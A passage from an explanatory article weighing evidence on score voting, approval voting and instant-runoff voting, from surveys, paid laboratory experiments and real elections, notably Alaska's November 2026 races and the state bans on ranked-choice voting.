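Voters exaggerated more on the score ballots, mostly upwards. Among people who gave both answers, Sanders scored 0.30 higher on the ballot than in the honest ratings, Cruz 0.33 higher, Trump 0.15 and Clinton 0.11. The rise was larger among voters who favoured another candidate on the same side. People who gave Clinton a 5 and Sanders less than 5 in the honest ratings raised Sanders by 0.65 on average, compared with 0.50 for everyone who had rated him below 5. These Clinton supporters may have been helping an ally against Trump. The effect is small on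 a five-point scale, and Sanders would have won with the honest ratings too.

The close match between scores and honest ratings is weaker evidence for score voting than it seems. Both questions used the same scale, so the match is hardly surprising, as the researchers acknowledge in ProMarket. People also gave their honest ratings after casting the four votes, so those who wanted to appear consistent could repeat their scores. And nobody had anything to gain by exaggerating in a survey.

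Some voters in the survey also made mistakes. The researchers corrected about 3.6 per cent of score ballots and 2.2 per cent of ranked ballots on which voters seemed to have reversed the numbers, for example by giving a favourite 1 instead of 5. On another 2 per cent of the ranked ballots with the long list, voters ranked the front-runner they liked less in their top three. They may have thought they had to rank a candidate to vote against them. Under IRV, leaving that candidate unranked would have been at least as effective.

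### Elections for money

Laboratory experiments create stakes by paying participants according to who wins. In one experiment, researchers gave each of 21 people a different position on a line from 0 to 20, with candidates at 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19. Each participant received 20 euros minus the distance between their own position and the winner's. Someone at 11 would get 19 euros if the centrist at 10 won, but 10 euros if the candidate at 1 did. Participants voted several times under the same rule and saw the results after each election, so they could learn which candidates had a chance.

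The payments also let researchers know what each person wants, which they can only estimate in a real election. A participant at 3 earns 18 euros if the candidate at 1 wins, 17 if the one at 6 wins and 9 if the one at 14 wins. Under plurality, this participant should switch from the candidate at 1 to the one at 6 as soon as earlier results show that the real race is between 6 and 14, because a win for 6 pays only one euro less than a win for 1 but eight euros more than a win for 14.

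The experiment compared plurality, a two-round system, approval voting and IRV. Under plurality and approval voting, participants mostly behaved as the theory of strategic voting predicts. The best strategy was harder to work out under the two-round system, and many participants seem to have used a shortcut, such as voting for their favorite of the three strongest candidates. Under IRV, participants mostly ranked the candidates sincerely.

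Some participants nevertheless had a reason not to rank sincerely under IRV. When everyone ranks sincerely, the centrist has at most five first choices. After the two extreme candidates are eliminated, their ballots pass to the moderates at 6 and 14, who then have at least eight votes each, and the centrist is eliminated next. If the moderate at 6 wins, a participant at 18 receives only 8 euros, compared with 12 if the centrist had won. That participant and others nearby could therefore have gained by ranking the centrist first, but they had to think through several eliminations to see this.

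This is better evidence than a survey would provide that strategic voting is hard under IRV, because participants lost money when they missed an opportunity. It supports the argument that voters can sometimes gain by compromising under IRV, but that these opportunities are hard to spot. But the sincere votes did not help the centrist, who would have beaten every rival one-on-one.

The experiment did not include score voting. The closest method it tested was approval voting, under which participants voted strategically once they had something at stake and information about the other voters. The sincere grading in the French and American experiments therefore may not carry over to real elections. Baujard and colleagues expect more strategy if a country adopted score voting, because parties and the media would explain to voters how to give their grades the most effect. For example, a party whose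 supporters gave its candidate a 3 out of 5 would have a reason to tell them to give a 5.

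## What happened where the voting method was changed

When a city or state adopts a new voting method, different people may run, campaigns may change, and voters may fill in their ballots differently. Recounting old ballots under a different method can't show these effects, because the candidates and ballots stay the same. Researchers study the effects by comparing a place before and after the change, or with a similar place that kept its old rules.

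Suppose turnout in a city rises from 30 to 36 per cent after it adopts IRV. A simple before-and-after study would put the effect at six percentage points. If turnout in a similar city that kept plurality rose from 31 to 35 per cent over the same period, the estimated effect falls to two points. That estimate is right only if turnout would have risen by the same amount in both cities without IRV. Cities choose whether to adopt IRV, and the ones that do may already have unusually active voters.

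A harder problem is that reforms often change several things at once. In 2020, Alaskans approved a reform by 174,032 votes to 170,251. It replaced party primaries with a single primary from which the top four candidates advance, introduced IRV for the general election, and required more disclosure of political donations. A comparison of Alaska before and after the reform measures the combined effect of all three changes.

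The new open primary probably helped Senator Lisa Murkowski, a moderate Republican, win re-election in 2022 more than IRV did. She had lost her party's primary in 2010 and might well have lost it again under the old rules. The open primary let her reach the general election, where she narrowly led on first choices, so plurality would also have elected her if everyone had voted for their first choice.

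### Candidates and winners

The number of council candidates in Minneapolis almost doubled between 2005 and 2013, according to research by David Kimball and Joseph Anthony that Ballotpedia quotes. The city first used IRV in 2009. But it dropped its primary at the same time, and candidates paid a filing fee of only $20, so IRV may not have caused the increase.

The most detailed evidence on winners comes from *Assessing Alaska's Top-4 Primary and Ranked Choice Voting Electoral Reform*, which studies the first state legislature elected under Alaska's new rules, in 2022. It looks at races between candidates who had also faced each other under the old rules, surveys candidates' positions, and examines the coalitions legislators formed. More extreme candidates ran after the reform, but the winners were more likely to be centrists willing to work with the other party, and policy seems to have become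 more moderate.

Rematches are a good test because the candidates stay roughly the same. But this was a set of case studies from a single election with new district boundaries, and Alaska's House already had a cross-party majority for several years before the reform. The result is consistent with the simulations in which IRV elected more moderate winners than plurality, but we can't tell from it how much of the change came from the primary.

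*Does Ranked Choice Voting Promote Legislative Bipartisanship?* (Hutchinson and Reilly, 2025) found that bipartisan co-sponsorship of bills in Congress rose in Maine's swing district after IRV was adopted, but not in its safe district. Both districts had adopted IRV, so the method alone cannot explain the difference. IRV may affect co-sponsorship only where elections are close. The change may also reflect the habits of Jared Golden, who was newly elected in the swing district in 2018 through vote transfers. Hutchinson, who works for FairVote, and Reilly call the direction of causation an open question. States with many independents and competitive races may be both more bipartisan and more likely to adopt IRV.

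### Turnout and campaigns

Dowling, Tolbert and colleagues (2024), in *Does ranked choice Voting Increase voter turnout and mobilization?*, used official records of who voted, which are more reliable than people's own reports. They found substantially higher turnout in places with IRV, and more direct contact between campaigns and voters, than in similar places without it. The contact could plausibly explain the higher turnout, since candidates who need second choices have reason to reach more voters. But cities with energetic campaigns may also be more likely to adopt IRV.

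A single high-turnout election shows much less. Alaska had its highest midterm turnout ever in November 2026 (Huang, 2026, *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections*), but it also had a Senate race that attracted national attention.

The political scientists Todd Donovan and Caroline Tolbert compared what candidates reported in cities with and without IRV. In a passage quoted by Ballotpedia, they write that candidates in IRV cities were more likely to describe their campaigns as less negative. Some also asked voters to support a rival as well as themselves. But the difference in tone did not hold for the most viable candidates. This weakens the case for IRV as a way to reduce negative campaigning, because leading candidates usually have the most money to spend on attacks.

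Candidates can also cooperate against a common opponent. In Alaska's 2026 race for governor, two Republicans, Treg Taylor and Dave Bronson, urged voters to rank "1-2-3, not JKT", meaning all three Republicans but not the Democrat, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins. More than 67 per cent of voters who put a Republican first ranked a second candidate, compared with 25 per cent of those who put Kreiss-Tomkins first. Huang credits the Republican campaign for this. Kreiss-Tomkins's supporters also had less reason to rank anyone else, because he was a front-runner and the only Democrat.

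### Ballot errors and understanding

*Overvotes, Overranks, and Skips* (Pettigrew and Radley, 2025) is a study of ranked ballots from about three million voters. In a typical ranked race, 4.8 per cent of voters marked their ballot improperly. Votes were about ten times more likely to be rejected for a marking error in ranked races than in races without ranking. The error rate was higher in areas with more racial minorities, lower incomes and less education.

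This is stronger evidence than most of the comparisons between cities, because places that use IRV usually still elect some offices by plurality. The two figures measure different things. Many improper marks are harmless, such as a repeated ranking of the same candidate, and rejections can still be rare after a tenfold increase. If one vote in 2,000 were rejected under plurality, one in 200 would be rejected under IRV. That would hardly ever change a result, but it could in a race as close as the 2026 one for Alaska's House District 30. Doug Massie beat the incumbent, Kevin McCabe, by three votes after the transfers, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026). McCabe requested a recount.

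Utah let its cities try IRV in a pilot program. Parry, Kidd and colleagues (2024) analysed surveys of the state's voters from 2021 and 2023 in *An Evaluation of the Ranked Choice Voting Pilot in Utah*. More than three-quarters of respondents found IRV easy to use, and majorities enjoyed it and wanted to keep it for at least local elections. Over 80 per cent were confident that officials counted their votes accurately. But about as many respondents preferred plurality as preferred IRV, and probably neither group was a majority.

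The surveys may overstate IRV's appeal elsewhere, because they focused partly on people who had used it, in cities whose leaders had chosen to join the pilot. They don't contradict the error rates, since most people can find a ballot easy even if one voter in 20 makes a mistake on it. Better instructions might reduce those mistakes. They would help less when voters know too little about the candidates to rank them, which is often the case according to *The impact of voter confusion in ranked choice voting* (Atkeson, McKown-Dawson and colleagues, 2024).

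### How many voters desert their favourite under plurality

Supporters of IRV hope it will free people from voting for the lesser evil. How much it can help depends on how many people do so now. Only about 5 per cent did in the American survey by Igersheim and colleagues.

More than 5 per cent of people may think strategically. In *Inferring Strategic Voting* (2013), the economists Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe used results from a Japanese general election instead of a survey. They estimated that between 63 and 85 per cent of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of those voters chose someone other than their favourite. The rest had no reason to, because a strategic voter whose favourite is a serious contender votes for that candidate.

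A low overall rate of insincere voting can therefore still damage small parties. If 15 per cent of voters prefer a candidate with no chance of winning, and a third of them vote for someone else, only 5 per cent of the electorate has voted insincerely, but the candidate has lost a third of their support. The figures also leave out politicians who never run because they expect to lose votes this way.

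Evidence on whether IRV makes voting more sincere is mixed. Most of the Utah voters surveyed said it made them more likely to vote for the candidate they preferred. But *Sincere, Strategic, or Something Else?*, a survey experiment set in a federal Senate election, found that IRV may reduce both strategic and sincere voting. More people were unsure how to decide, and their choices were neither strategic nor sincere. Many participants may have been unfamiliar with IRV, so the uncertainty could fade with practice.

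### Approval voting in Fargo and St. Louis

No American city elects its officials by score voting with more than two possible scores. The closest public test is approval voting, the two-score version, which Fargo first used in 2020 and St. Louis in 2021.

| Election | Candidates | Approvals per ballot | Leading candidates' support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fargo commission, 2020 (two seats) | 7 | 2.3 | Both winners above 50% |
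| Fargo mayor, 2022 | 7 | 1.6 | About 65% |
| St. Louis mayoral primary, 2021 | 4 | 1.6 | 57% |
| St. Louis mayoral primary, 2025 | 4 | 1.4 | 68% |

The figure of 2.3 is less high than it looks, because voters were filling two seats and could have named two candidates under the old rules. In the races for mayor, many people must have cast bullet votes, approving only one candidate. If voters who approved at least one candidate averaged 1.6 approvals, at least 40 per cent of them approved only one. If they averaged 1.4, at least 60 per cent did. The ballots do not show why, but some of these voters may have feared that approving a second candidate would hurt their favourite, and others may have liked only one.

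St. Louis uses approval voting in its primary, and the top two candidates go on to a second election. In both 2021 and 2025, the primary leader also won one-on-one. Tishaura Jones led Cara Spencer by 57 per cent to 46 in the 2021 primary and won the second election by about 52 to 48. In 2025 Spencer led by 68 to 33 and won by about 64 to 36. Under the old system, Lyda Krewson won the decisive Democratic primary in 2017 with 32 per cent.

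St. Louis also combined two reforms, adopting approval voting and replacing party primaries with a nonpartisan one at the same time. The results are mildly encouraging for approval voting, but they provide little evidence about score voting because voters could not give a candidate an intermediate score. We also cannot tell from them whether campaigns would teach voters to use only the ends of a longer scale.

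Fargo can no longer use approval voting. North Dakota's governor vetoed a ban in 2023, but his successor signed another, HB 1297, on 15 April 2025. Ballotpedia lists the law among that year's bans on ranked-choice voting, but it also prohibits approval voting. In 2024, Missouri voters approved a constitutional amendment that bans ranked-choice voting and limits each voter to one vote per office, with an exception that lets St. Louis keep its voting method.

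### Alaska's election in November 2026

Alaska used IRV in three statewide contests in its November 2026 general election. In two of them, a candidate won a majority of first choices, so officials did not count the lower rankings. FairVote used the anonymous ballot records in the Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Results* (2026) to work out what the last round would have been.

| Office | Leader on first choices | Did officials count lower rankings? | Last two candidates |
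|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins (D), 51.1% | No | Kreiss-Tomkins 57.4%, Bernadette Wilson (R) 42.6% (unofficial) |
| US Senate | Mary Peltola (D), 50.1% | No | Peltola 52.1%, Dan S. Sullivan (R) 47.9% (unofficial) |
| US House | Nick Begich (R), 47.5% | Yes | Begich 51.35%, Bill Hill (independent) 48.65% |

In all three elections, the candidate with the most first-choice votes won, so plurality would have elected the same people from the same ballots. By contrast, IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner in the August 2022 special election.

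The House race came closest to a reversal. Eric Hafner, a Democrat serving a 20-year federal prison sentence, had never lived in Alaska, and his own state party asked people to support Hill instead (Hanson 2026, *Forget the second Dan Sullivan. Eric Hafner was Alaska’s bigger spoiler*). Hafner still received 22,734 first choices, more than Begich's lead of 16,504 over Hill. When Hafner was eliminated under IRV, 10,703 of the ballots he then held went to Hill and 1,628 to Begich, which helped cut Begich's lead to 7,368.

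The other 11,504 ballots ranked neither finalist. Hill would have needed 82 per cent of them to win, and he received 87 per cent of the ballots in Hafner's pile that did rank one of the two. If these voters had split the same way, Hill would have won by about 1,100 votes. They may well have felt differently, since people who ignored their party's advice and ranked nobody else may have disliked both finalists. But IRV could transfer only the preferences that voters wrote down, and enough were missing here that they could have changed the winner.

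### Two candidates named Dan Sullivan

In the Senate race, a retired teacher named Daniel J. Sullivan ran against the incumbent, Senator Dan S. Sullivan. The state's Supreme Court allowed him to stay on the ballot. The New York Times reported that Democrats had recruited him to take votes from the senator. The teacher, Peltola and the party's Senate campaign committee all denied this. State and federal investigations were still open when Alaska certified the election.

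Officials certified Peltola's victory on 23 November, and the senator conceded the next day. She won 50.14 per cent of first choices and beat him by 12,521 votes, while the second Sullivan received 4,765 (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*). The senator would have lost even with all of the second Sullivan's votes.

A candidate who shares a senator's name can change the winner in a closer race. Suppose a challenger gets 48,000 votes, the senator 47,000 and the namesake 5,000. If 4,000 of the namesake's votes were meant for the senator, the senator should have had 51,000 of the 100,000 votes. Plurality elects the challenger instead, and no further count can correct the mistake.

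Under IRV, the namesake is eliminated, and the outcome depends on those voters' second choices. If 2,000 of the 4,000 ranked the senator second and the namesake's other voters ranked nobody else, the senator wins by 49,000 to 48,000. If only 800 did, the challenger wins by 48,000 to 47,800. Voters who are unsure which Sullivan is which can safely rank both. IRV gives the least protection to the most completely misled voters, who are certain they marked the senator and so have little reason to rank the other Sullivan.

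Hutchinson (2026), in *Did the “second Dan Sullivan” affect Alaska's U.S. Senate election?*, used the ballot record to see whether Daniel J. Sullivan's supporters preferred Peltola or Senator Dan Sullivan. Thirty-four per cent ranked Peltola higher, 23 per cent ranked the senator higher, and 43 per cent ranked neither. Of those who preferred Peltola, 73 per cent put the Democrat first for governor, which suggests that many were casting a protest vote.

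Hutchinson concludes that Alaskans knew what they were doing. That seems right for most who ranked a second candidate, but anyone who mistook the teacher for the senator is probably among the 43 per cent who ranked neither. Even if everyone in that group had wanted the senator, he would have gained only about 2,000 votes.

The danger was easier to see during the count. Hanson (2026) reported in *Ranked-Choice Twist* that on 8 November Peltola led the senator by only 637 votes, while the second Sullivan had 3,600. If that had been the final count under plurality, 638 votes mistakenly cast for the second Sullivan would have been enough to cost the senator his seat. Under IRV, officials would have gone on to count lower rankings, which favoured the senator overall. More of the second Sullivan's supporters ranked Peltola next, but the other minor candidate, the Republican Gerald Heikes, had more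 votes than the second Sullivan. On Hutchinson's figures, 41 per cent of Heikes's ballots would have gone to the senator and 18 per cent to Peltola. In the final count, transfers from both minor candidates would have gained the senator about 900 votes, so a lead of 637 might not have survived.

Neither method lets a namesake defeat a candidate whom more than half of the voters put first. When no candidate has that majority, the tactic is less reliable under IRV, because it works only if the misled voters don't also rank the candidate whose name was copied. Running a namesake is one version of a common tactic, which is to promote another candidate to draw votes from an opponent. Hutchinson cites a report that political groups allied with the two main parties spent over $16.5 million in 2026 on promoting independent and minor-party candidates in more than 40 congressional races, intended to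 split the vote in this way.

### Repeals, adoptions and bans

Alaskans voted on their election system for the third time on the same day. In 2024 they had kept it by 160,973 votes to 160,230, according to the Alaska Lieutenant Governor's Office's *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount* (2024). The margin was much wider in 2026, with 53.5 per cent against repeal in the unofficial count of 13 November. Huang puts the result at about 54 to 46 with the remaining ballots included.

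Percival explains that repeal would have ended the disclosure rules as well as IRV and brought back party primaries, so some Alaskans may have voted no mainly to keep the open primary. Supporters of the system said it rewarded politicians who reach beyond their party's base. Critics said it confused voters and let little-known candidates advance with minimal support. That last complaint is about the primary, because its top-four rule lets such candidates through.

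The use of IRV has grown from ten American cities in 2016 to what will probably be more than 50 cities, counties and states, according to Sumpter's *A big night for ranked choice voting* (2026). Mantell, also writing for FairVote, said two days after the 2026 election that IRV was on course to win 36 of its last 38 city ballot measures. One of these was in Irvine, California, where IRV led in the early count, according to Winger's *Ranked Choice Voting Leads in Longmont, Colorado and Irvine, California* (2026).

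IRV has done much worse in statewide votes. Nevadans approved it in 2022 but rejected the same proposal in 2024, when voters in Colorado, Idaho and Oregon also rejected IRV. Burlington's voters repealed IRV in 2010, a year after it failed to elect the Condorcet winner, but the city has since restored it, first for council elections and then for mayor.

Nineteen states now ban ranked-choice voting. Six passed bans in 2024 and six more in 2025, followed by Indiana in February 2026 and Ohio in March, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio becomes second state this year to ban ranked-choice voting* (2026). Ohio's ban has an exception because the state's constitution gives cities some power over their own elections. Utah is not among the 19, but its pilot program expired on 1 January 2026. In the 2026 legislative sessions, Ballotpedia (2026) counted 36 bills to allow or require ranked-choice voting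 and 18 to prohibit or repeal it. An opinion article in The Blaze reports that Maine's highest court blocked an attempt to extend ranked-choice voting to more elections.

In most legislative votes on the bans, nearly all Republicans were in favour and nearly all Democrats against, according to *Report Explores Partisan Preferences Toward Ranked Choice Voting*, from IGPA, a policy institute at the University of Illinois. Republicans mostly cite confusion and slow counts, while Democrats ask why a ban is necessary. In Alaska's 2024 repeal vote, support for repeal was higher in districts that gave more support to the Republican presidential candidate.

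Research on ballot errors gives some support to the complaint about confusion. The complaint about delay is weaker, at least in Alaska, which accepts some absentee ballots up to 15 days after an election and would have to wait for them under plurality too.

Vice President JD Vance has objected that "the person who wins the most votes should win" (quoted in Skinner, 2026, *Map shows where each state stands on ranked choice voting*). He was restating the plurality rule, without explaining why first choices alone should decide, and all three of Alaska's statewide winners in 2026 would have met his standard. President Trump has called IRV a Democratic scam, but a Republican won the only one of those three races in which officials counted lower rankings.
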